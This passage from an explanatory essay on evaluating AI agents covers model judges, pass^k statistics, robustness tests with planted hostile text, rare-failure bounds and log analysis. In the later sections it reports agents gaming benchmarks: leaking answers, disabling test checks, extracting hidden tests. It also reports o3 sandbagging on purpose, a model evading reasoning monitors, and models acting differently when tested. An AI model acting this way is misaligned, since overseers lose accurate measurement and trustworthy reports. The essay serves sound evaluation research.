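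| τ²-bench, benchmark scoring | 87% | 80% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 mini judge | 59% | 98% |

In both studies, the judge passed more of the successes than the benchmark did, but a larger share of its passes were wrong. The share of passes confirmed as correct also depends on how often the agents succeeded, so comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

The studies disagree more about the benchmarks' own scoring, probably because the tasks differ. A web agent asked to find a suitable phone in online classifieds might choose a valid listing that the scoring rule's author didn't foresee. A τ-bench task, by contrast, has only one correct final database. Many of τ²-bench's airline tasks also require the agent to refuse a request. A judge that mainly checks whether the user got what they wanted will do fairly well on the classifieds task and badly on the airline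 ones.

Results from finance are more encouraging. In *AgenticFinBench*, the automated score matched the experts' settled preference between two answers about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Tian and colleagues used programs for criteria with a definite answer and two independent model judges for the rest. They referred 236 of the judges' 484 pairs of grades (48.8%) for further examination. This referral rate is not an error rate, and only 35 of the referred pairs came with a proposed correction.

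The experts' adjustments changed the overall scores only modestly. On a scale of 0 to 100, the averages for the three agents fell by 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5 points, and the ranking stayed the same. But DSH's lead over OpenClaw in the contest for second place shrank from 1.8 points to 0.8.

These findings are compatible with the failures on τ²-bench. A judge can see whether a financial report explains its reasoning by reading the report, and a detailed rubric specifies what to look for. But to recognize a forbidden write, the judge has to connect a tool call with a condition in the policy and perhaps with a fact from much earlier in the conversation.

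A judge can also agree with experts on most runs and still miss a serious kind of error. If one run in 100 contains a forbidden write, a judge that misses all of these writes but grades every other run correctly will agree with the experts 99% of the time.

### Do the errors multiply?

A judge is often only one of several models in an evaluation. Other models may write the tasks and play the customer. Caban argued in August 2026 that errors at these stages compound, and proposed an upper limit on the validity of the whole evaluation:

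V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how well the tasks represent the ability in question, V₂ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V₃ is how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. Each ranges from 0 to 1. In Caban's earlier example, losses of 30%, 20% and 25% leave at most 42%.

To test the formula, suppose three stages independently reverse the verdict in 30%, 20% and 25% of runs. No stage reverses it in 42% of runs, and in another 14% exactly two stages do, so the errors cancel out. The final verdict is therefore right in 56% of runs, which means 42% isn't an upper limit on correct verdicts. However, 56% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

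The result also depends on whether the errors affect the same runs. If all the errors at the other two stages fall within the 30% of runs that already have a bad task, the remaining 70% are unaffected. Caban acknowledges that the formula assumes the errors are independent.

Shared errors can also go undetected. If one model wrongly believes that a certain kidney result is safe for the clinic's drug, and the same model writes the case, plays the patient and grades the run, nothing in the evaluation will reveal the mistake. Caban warns that validity estimates from other evaluations may be too optimistic when one provider's models do everything. This concern partly applies to the τ²-bench study, in which GPT-4.1 mini played the customer, powered one of the agents and served as the main judge.

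No one has directly measured the full product for real benchmarks. Caban examined five benchmark configurations and couldn't calculate it for any of them. Most use a fixed program as the grader, so V₃, which measures agreement between graders, doesn't apply to them. WebArena uses a model judge for some tasks, but Caban found no published comparison of that judge with people. The partial figures are also rough. For example, the entries for τ-bench's retail tasks combine a V₂ from retail with a V₁ of 0.62, which comes from the idle agent's 38% success rate on the airline tasks.

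The individual errors are well documented, though. On τ²-bench, changing only the evaluator turned 929 failures into passes. *Lost in Simulation* found that changing only the simulated customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Researchers could find out how such errors combine by running one agent with both real and simulated customers and having both people and models grade every run.

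### How to validate a judge

Before relying on a language model as a judge, an evaluator should compare its grades with those of human graders on runs not used to write or adjust its instructions. The human graders should work separately and blind, with everything they need to reach a correct verdict. If they can't agree on what counts as a pass, the judge has no fixed standard to meet.

Caban suggests a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. The two higher values are Caban's own proposals. In the τ²-bench study, the annotators' kappa was 0.69 for the task, 0.48 for commitment and about 0.31 for policy. Kappa and alpha aren't identical, but these labels would clearly be too unreliable for deciding whether to deploy an agent.

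The evaluator should then report false passes and false failures separately. Let a be the share of bad runs that the judge passes, b the share of good runs that it fails, and p the share of all runs that it passes. The agent's true success rate s is then

s = (p − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

For GPT-4.1 mini without the policy, a is 0.89 and b is 0.02. If this judge passes 94% of an agent's runs, the formula gives a true success rate of about 56%, compared with about 44% if it passes 93%. A one-point change in the judge's pass rate therefore changes the estimate by about 11 points, so this judge is almost useless for comparing two agents. For GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, a one-point change in the pass rate changes the estimate by about two points. The formula also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every agent, which an evaluator would have to check.

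Severe failures need their own test set. A judge that catches all 11 severe failures in a test could still miss nearly a quarter of severe failures overall. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5%, an evaluator needs 59 independent cases with no misses. If one run in 100 contains a severe failure, finding 59 would take a random sample of about 5,900 runs.

It's more practical to collect severe cases deliberately. The clinic could take logs of acceptable runs, remove the kidney lookup from each, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. It should include the unedited runs too, because a judge that rejected every run would catch every severe case. The clinic would still need a random sample to estimate how often the agent succeeds in ordinary use.

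The evaluator can also require the judge to quote the evidence for each verdict, and have a program check that the quotation exists. Caban had three language models classify research papers and quote the sentences that supported their answers. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations weren't in the papers. An invented quotation is a good reason to have a person review the run. The check won't catch quotations that are real but irrelevant.

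Adding more judges is less certain to help, and a panel needs validation just as a single judge does. Caban recommends using models from at least two providers, because models tend to favour their own output. But Caban cites a study by Gurram (2026) in which a panel of three models agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.43, while GPT-4o mini alone reached 0.57 and two people reached 0.84 with each other.

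A judge needs to be validated again after any change to its model, its instructions or the material it reads, because adding the policy alone made GPT-5.6 Sol mark most of the correct runs as failures.

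## Repeating and varying the task

Even a perfect judge grades only the run it is given. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the clinic's agent could check a patient's kidney result in one run and skip the check when given the same case again. A different word early in a run can lead to a different tool call, which can change the rest of the run.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent based on a Claude Sonnet model that attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time, a difference that can't be seen from a single run. Repeats tended to do worse than the benchmark's saved run on tasks where that run had succeeded, and better where it had failed. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, so an agent's overall score can look stable while its results on individual tasks vary.

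### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k runs of the same task. Chen and colleagues used it in 2021 for models that write code. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that the agent succeeds in all k runs. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task and its runs are independent, it will succeed eight times running with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43. It is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight.

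The right measure depends on whether someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. A programmer can do this with patches, but a clinic can't do it with prescription renewals. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with five runs per task, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Astra is therefore the better choice for a user who needs the first attempt to be right on those tasks, even though Opus 5.5 can solve more of them.

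Evaluators have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. With 4 successes in 5 runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 0.60. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. The matching estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k).

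The pass^k formula is correct on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and interprets this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time. With 9 successes in 10 runs the estimate would be 20%, and with 10 it would be 100%. Evaluators who want to report pass^8 need many more than ten runs.

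They also have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and solves each of the others 60% of the time. Its average success rate is 80%, and raising that to the fourth power gives about 0.41. But its pass^4 is the average of 1 and 0.6⁴, or about 0.56. An agent that always solved 80% of the tasks and never solved the rest would have the same average success rate but a pass^4 of 0.80.

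Current models differ in this way. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, 20 times each in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%, so it must solve a large group of tasks almost every time. Kimi-K3 was only 9 points behind on average success (57.4%) but 30 points behind on pass^20 (17.6%). Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 11%. These pass^20 figures are slightly high because the researchers raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs counts as 0.36 under that method but 0 under the formula above.

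Repeated runs also help distinguish inconsistency from inability. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 31% in all three. It never solved any task in another group of 18, so more attempts at those would probably not help.

For estimating an agent's average score, extra tasks are usually worth more than extra runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the uncertainty that comes from repeated attempts from the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. With T tasks and K runs of each, the standard error of the average is roughly

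√((variance between tasks + variance within tasks ÷ K) ÷ T)

In the 87-task experiment, the variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. One run per task would give a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, and five runs would reduce it only to 4.2. Doubling the number of tasks and running each once would reduce it to 3.2.

### Four parts of reliability

An agent can succeed often and still be hard to rely on, for example if it is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The table gives the main measure for each part.

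| Part | Measure (1 is best) | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Success rate under changed conditions ÷ ordinary success rate, capped at 1 | Reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 | The agent rates its confidence after finishing |
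| Safety | 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations) | GPT-4o reads each run for violations |

The consistency measure is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for one it solves half the time. At a success rate of 80%, it is only 0.36. The full consistency score also includes how much the agent's actions and costs vary between runs.

The predictability measure gives higher scores to agents that report lower confidence when they are wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence scores 0.79. Its confidence is correct on average, but a user can't tell from it which runs to check. An agent with the same success rate that reports 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails scores 0.97.

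The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because good scores elsewhere could hide a rare disaster.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

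Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models were much better at estimating their average success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

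Part of this gap between accuracy and reliability may come from the consistency measure. An old model that fails a task every time scores 1 for consistency, while a new model that solves it 60% of the time scores 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a fixed set of failures is easier to guard against than unpredictable ones. That is true if somebody knows which tasks the agent will fail, but a user who doesn't know would be better off with the new model. The pass^k metric doesn't have this problem, because it gives no credit for failing consistently.

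The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and 26 airline tasks are too few to separate models with similar scores. Its more modest claim, that average success is a poor guide to consistency, has better support. The large difference in pass^20 between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 is independent evidence for it.

### Changing the conditions

An agent might succeed 20 times in a row only because its tools never failed and nobody interfered. Evaluators have to change these conditions to find out whether it would still succeed. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". Rewording the instructions reduced some models' performance more, particularly on the GAIA benchmark.

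The good results with failing tools are less impressive than they look. The software triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About a tenth of the faults remain after all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so an agent would see an error in about 2% of its calls.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) used a harsher test called BACKDROP. It took 618 tasks from a simulated set of nine apps and changed the agent's surroundings while keeping the correct end state the same. For example, a user asks the agent to set a particular password, and a friend sends an email telling the agent to use a different one. The table shows the share of its earlier successes that the average model lost after each change.

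| Change | Successes lost |
|---|---|
| Somebody without authority asks for a change to the user's instructions | 42.2% |
| A tool reports an error without saying whether the action went through | 21.8% |
| A message asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve | 19.3% |
| Text planted in a record asks for an unrelated action | 9.7% |

With all the changes present, the average success rate of the 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. GPT-6 Astra fell from 90.8% to 72.5%, which moved it from fifth place to first. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 92.5% of ordinary runs, but with all the changes present, it succeeded in at least one attempt on only 44% of the tasks, even with four attempts per task.

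These percentages depend on how the researchers built the test. Agents lost 3.6% of their successes when the planted text appeared in an email and 24.3% when it appeared in a text message. In 195 of the 206 scenarios, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages, which may have made a friend's request seem more relevant.

An evaluator also has to record whether the agent encountered the problem. Otherwise, an agent that never opened the file gets the same credit as one that read the hostile text and ignored it. With all the changes present, agents saw the planted text in 56% of runs. They obeyed it in 10% of all runs, but in almost 20% of the runs where they saw it.

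### Which variations are the same task?

A varied run should count as the same task if the same results are acceptable, the same rules apply, and the agent can still get what it needs to succeed.

| Variation | Same task? |
|---|---|
| Reworded request | Yes, if it keeps every detail and gives no extra help |
| Failing tool | Yes, if the agent can retry or use another tool |
| Changed data format | Yes, if the meaning is still clear |
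| Persistent user | Yes, unless the user adds a relevant fact or changes the request |
| Hostile text in a document | Yes, but evaluators should report it separately as a security test |

Rewording a task can easily change it by accident. In one GAIA-style example from Rabanser and colleagues, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out either. This makes the task easier and could hide a model's sensitivity to wording.

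A failing tool can change the correct result. If the clinic's lookup tool is down for a minute, the agent should try again and then renew as usual. If the tool is down all day and there is no other source, the agent should hand the case to a clinician, as in Run C.

There is less evidence about persistent users. The simulated users in Li and colleagues' tests always cooperate. Rabanser and colleagues checked whether τ-bench agents gave in to emotional appeals, threats or false claims of authority, but they didn't vary how hard the customers pushed. A direct test would be to repeat a refused request several times and check whether the agent's answer changes. But if a patient reveals on the third attempt that she has run out of a drug that is dangerous to stop suddenly, the agent faces a new task.

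Hostile text needs separate treatment because attackers can keep trying until they find wording that works. An agent that resists 98% of a fixed set of attacks therefore won't necessarily resist 98% of future attacks. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their framework.

Evaluators should not include varied runs of the same task in pass^k, because pass^k measures how an agent's results differ under the same conditions. Instead, evaluators should report the success rate under each variation beside the ordinary success rate.

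### Rare, severe failures

Suppose the clinic's agent completes 300 test runs without a serious violation. If its true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

So 300 clean runs rule out only violation rates above about 1%. An agent that handles 10,000 renewals a month could still commit 100 serious violations in that month. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the clinic would need about 30,000 clean runs. Many safety-critical industries require failure rates much lower than that.

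The real bound is often higher. If the judge catches only half of the violations, the bound doubles to 2%. If the 300 runs are five runs each of 60 tasks, they also contain less information than runs of 300 different tasks. In the 87-task experiment, the correlation between scores on the same task was 0.78. If violations clustered as strongly, the 300 runs would be equivalent to about 73 independent runs (300 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.78)), and the bound would be about 4%.

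Seeking out dangerous situations is more efficient than waiting for them, as with severe cases for testing a judge. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend concentrating tests where failures are more likely or more severe. For example, the clinic could run 300 different cases of patients with failing kidneys. If the agent never renews the drug wrongly, the bound on this mistake is 1% for such patients. If these patients account for 1 in 50 of the clinic's requests, the bound across all requests is 1 in 5,000. This calculation depends on the 1 in 50 figure being right, and it doesn't cover other mistakes.

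Severity matters as much as frequency. Pan and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and the safety score in the table above is based on the same product. But the product can hide a rare dangerous act, as the clinic's weighted scores did. For example, a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 10% of runs and a severe one (severity 1) in 2.5% of runs both give a risk of 0.025.

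The choice of severity weights can also distort the result. Rabanser and colleagues use 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. They instruct GPT-4o to rate the severity of exposing personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10, but the scoring treats this as medium, only twice as serious as a minor violation. Pan and colleagues add that agents tend to have many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. A few hundred runs may include no catastrophic failures, and the average severity will then be far too low.

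The clinic should therefore report an upper bound for severe violations alongside its count of minor ones, for example "12 minor violations in 300 runs; no severe violations, with an upper bound of 1%". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly recommends reporting both the frequency and the severity of errors, and keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score. It also recommends doing more runs where mistakes would have worse consequences, and having evaluators set minimum acceptable results before testing starts.

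Even 30,000 clean runs in a simulator wouldn't establish a rate of 1 in 10,000 in real use. The 3 ÷ n rule applies only to runs drawn independently from the same population as the runs the evaluator wants to predict. Simulated runs often share the same database, task templates and simulated user, so a dangerous situation the designers overlooked will be missing from all of them. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents can encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so real tasks have no fixed distribution to sample from.

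Real failures can also happen together. If the hospital's laboratory changes its date format, every renewal that day may have the same problem. Users can change their behaviour too, and patients who learn that the agent gives in on the third request will start asking three times.

The agent also changes. Pan and colleagues say that evidence applies to the exact configuration that evaluators tested, so any change to the model, its instructions or its tools requires new tests of whatever the change could affect. For example, if the clinic replaces the agent's model, its 300 clean runs are evidence about the old agent.

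## Reading the logs

Repeating a task doesn't help if the task is broken. If the stored answer to an airline task includes a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent that follows the policy will fail every time, and more runs will only strengthen the false impression that it is incompetent. Somebody has to read the log, the stored record of the run, to discover that the test was wrong.

### What a complete log contains

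Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent had before its first action, such as the task, the policy, the list of tools and any instructions from the model provider. The execution is the agent's loop, including all the model's text, tool calls, results and error messages. The outputs are the final submission, the reason the run stopped, and the grading. Because graders can make mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader received and the rubric it applied.

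An evaluator may need only some of this, depending on the question. The table uses Run B, in which the clinic's agent skipped the kidney check.

| Question about Run B | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Did the agent read a kidney result before renewing? | Tool calls and results, in order |
| Did it break a rule that it had been given? | Also the policy, exactly as the agent received it |
| Did a limit on steps prevent it from checking? | The limit and the reason the run stopped |
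| Why did the grader pass the run? | The grader's material, rubric and verdict |

### From a question to a measurement

Kirgis and colleagues propose four steps for analysing logs. The first is to choose the claim to test, because this determines how much evidence the evaluator needs. To show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, a few confirmed cases are enough. People can check each suspected case by hand, so the search should be broad to miss as few real cases as possible. An evaluator who wants to know how often agents do something, or whether it helps them succeed, has to worry about false alarms as much as missed cases.

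The next step is to check that the log contains everything needed to answer the question. An evaluator can't decide whether an agent cheated, for example, without seeing the instructions that defined what was allowed.

The third step is to label the logs and check the labels against human judgement. The evaluator starts with a broad question, reads some logs and narrows the question until it has a definite answer. "Did the agent check the patient's kidneys?" might become "Did a tool return a kidney result from the past twelve months before the agent renewed the prescription?" A language model can then apply the question to thousands of logs, and people check its labels on a sample of logs that nobody used to write the question.

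Finally, the evaluator compares the labels with the outcomes. If agents cheat almost exclusively in runs that they fail anyway, cheating has hardly inflated their scores. A useful measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with the behaviour ÷ success rate without it

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that agents were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed when they used tools to verify their work. This doesn't prove that verifying causes success, because agents may have more time left for checking when a task is easy. An evaluator could test whether it does by requiring the check in a random half of the runs.

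### Half of the airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, using runs by agents based on 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To develop their rubric, they looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and relatively high failure rates among the more capable agents. Two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read logs of failed runs and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers also checked every task themselves.

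They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks.

| Flaw | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The stored answer conflicts with the policy | 9 | It cancels a basic economy ticket that meets none of the conditions for cancelling |
| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | They don't specify which reservation to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The stored answer has a different date of birth from the one the tool returns |

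Removing the flawed tasks raised the average pass^5 (success in all five runs) across the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Exactly half of the tasks were flawed, so the average on those must have been about 1.6%.

Removing tasks that agents usually fail will raise the average whatever the reason for the failures, and the researchers had used low success rates to find candidates, so the rise isn't evidence that the tasks were flawed. The defects they documented are better evidence, as is a separate review by a team at Amazon, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after finishing their own. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues also flagged. The two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, for a kappa of about 0.64. Since 40% of the tasks were flagged by both reviews and 58% by at least one, "half" is a reasonable summary but not an exact count.

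Agents with similar scores also behaved differently in the logs. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A model judge counted only the runs in which the agent, after this pressure, granted the improper refund, credit or upgrade the customer had asked for. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy roughly four times as often.

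An airline would want to know this, but the fourfold figure is probably imprecise, because it comes from only 65 runs per model if each agent attempted each task five times. Kirgis and colleagues report how well their judges identified flawed tasks, but not how well they identified persuasion.

### Other studies that used these tasks

Any study that used the original airline tasks has the same problem, even if the rest of the work was careful. Its success rates probably understate what the agents can do.

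Cao and colleagues count a run as a success only if it passes the benchmark's own check and follows the policy. No run can do both on the nine airline tasks whose stored answers conflict with the policy, so even a perfect agent could score no more than 82% on the airline tasks. Some of the "corrupt successes" they found may come from these nine tasks, where an agent had to break the policy to pass. Their examples of agents misinforming customers are still good evidence, because they depend on what the agents said and what the tools returned.

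Comparisons between agents are more reliable than absolute scores because every agent faced the same flawed tasks. But an agent that ignores the policy can gain points on those nine tasks, so it could rank above an agent that follows it.

Rabanser and colleagues avoided most of this by leaving out the airline tasks with known errors. The audit doesn't cover τ-bench's retail tasks, and its count can't be applied directly to the successor, τ²-bench. That benchmark needs its own audit because its scoring also marks some good runs as failures.

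A shared scaffold can invalidate results even when the tasks are sound. The official τ-bench repository includes a scaffold that gives the agent worked examples before it starts. Kapoor and colleagues found from their logs that some of these examples were benchmark tasks, and they had to exclude the scaffold from their analysis after paying for the runs. Anyone who used it without noticing would have reported inflated scores.

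### Shortcuts

Unlike broken tasks, which usually lower scores, shortcuts raise them. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks and costing about $40,000. They used language models to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks. In eight cases, an agent meant to research a question on the web instead found the benchmark's answers in a paper or on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

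Evaluators can also use logs to distinguish between kinds of failure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. On the flight-booking tasks, they found agents paying with the wrong card.

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's past evaluations for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. In "solution contamination", the agent finds information that improperly reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

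| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up or installed a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (attacks on servers) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the specified weakness | 4.8% |

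These shares are lower bounds. Most are too small to matter unless two agents are almost tied, but 4.8% could easily change a ranking.

Other evaluators have found larger effects. The company Scale AI blocked its agents' access to Hugging Face, and their performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so a model could succeed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

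The CAISI definition depends on what the evaluator intended, and ignores whether the agent knew it was doing something wrong. This makes sense for measurement, because an agent that finds the answer by accident has still not shown that it can solve the task. But the definition would be an unfair test of the agent's honesty, since judging honesty requires evidence about what the instructions allowed.

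### Three answers from one set of runs

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

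The result depends enormously on how METR counts these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense if the goal is to estimate how often a user would get honest work from the model. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting a cheat as a success measures skill at finding hidden answers, which is useless in most jobs because an employer's problems don't come with them.

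Leaving the runs out is neutral only if the model would have done about as well on them as on comparable runs where it didn't cheat. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have produced different figures. The problem extends beyond this model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that METR tests as getting harder to measure.

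### Is it worth the trouble?

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to reading logs. One is that evaluators should build better benchmarks instead. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents become more capable.

The objection is right about many of the τ-bench flaws. A careful author could have caught a wrong date of birth, for example, without running an agent. But Yao and colleagues built τ-bench carefully, and half of its airline tasks still seem to have been flawed. Reading logs is also one of the best ways to improve a benchmark. Once its flaws are fixed, evaluators may need to read fewer logs for each new agent, though a new model can still find a loophole that earlier ones missed.

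Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where a shortcut may not work. This is their reply to another objection, that results are what matter and so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route deserves the credit. The SWE-bench example supports them. An agent can copy a fix from a later version of the software only because the benchmark uses old bugs, and a newly reported bug has no later version to copy from.

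A valid route that the benchmark's author didn't expect should still pass, and evaluators need the log to tell it from a shortcut.

The last objection is that log analysis relies on language models as judges, which brings back the problem of unreliable graders, and that very long logs are expensive to read. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than doing additional runs.

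Their own results support only part of this. The table compares each judge with the researchers' manual review.

| Judge | Tasks flagged | Flagged tasks that were really flawed | Flawed tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The judges found nearly all the flawed tasks but also flagged many sound ones. If the researchers had trusted GPT-5, they would have thrown out 12 good tasks. The judges were useful because people checked their work, which was manageable for 50 tasks but wouldn't be for 50,000 logs. In earlier experiments with τ²-bench, some judges passed almost every forbidden change to the database, even though they had the full transcript and the policy.

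The argument about additional runs is stronger. An agent could attempt the task with the wrong date of birth a hundred times without its score revealing the mistake. But Kirgis and colleagues give no figures for the cost of log analysis, and some of them work for organisations that make tools for it.

### What a log can leave out

A log contains only what the software recorded. Some agents delegate work to other agents or pursue several lines of work at once, and a log of the main agent may omit that work. If a second agent had read the kidney result and the log left it out, Run A would look like Run B. Before concluding that an agent skipped a step, the clinic should compare the log with the record system's list of who opened which records.

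Two logs labeled with the same model name may come from different models. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep its name.

The model's written reasoning is another problem, though it can be extremely informative. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. In another case, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its answers alone would never have revealed what it had considered.

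But the reasoning a model writes may not describe what determined its action. The clinic's agent might write, "The kidney result is normal, so I can renew," when it would have renewed whatever the result was. Changing the result, as in the earlier test, would reveal this. Tool calls are better evidence of what happened, because the software records them independently of the model's explanation.

Training can make the reasoning less informative, because a model penalized for writing about bad intentions may learn to stop writing about them without changing what it does. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. That may not be enough to keep reasoning informative, though. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. So although a written plan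 to deceive the user is a serious warning, not finding one is only weak reassurance.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better than usual or, more surprisingly, worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models but were less reliable for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

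This is hard to correct by reading more logs from the same test, because a model may recognise the test without mentioning it. Zvi believes GPT-6 Astra already did. OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic and checks whether the results match behaviour in real use.

### Who may read them

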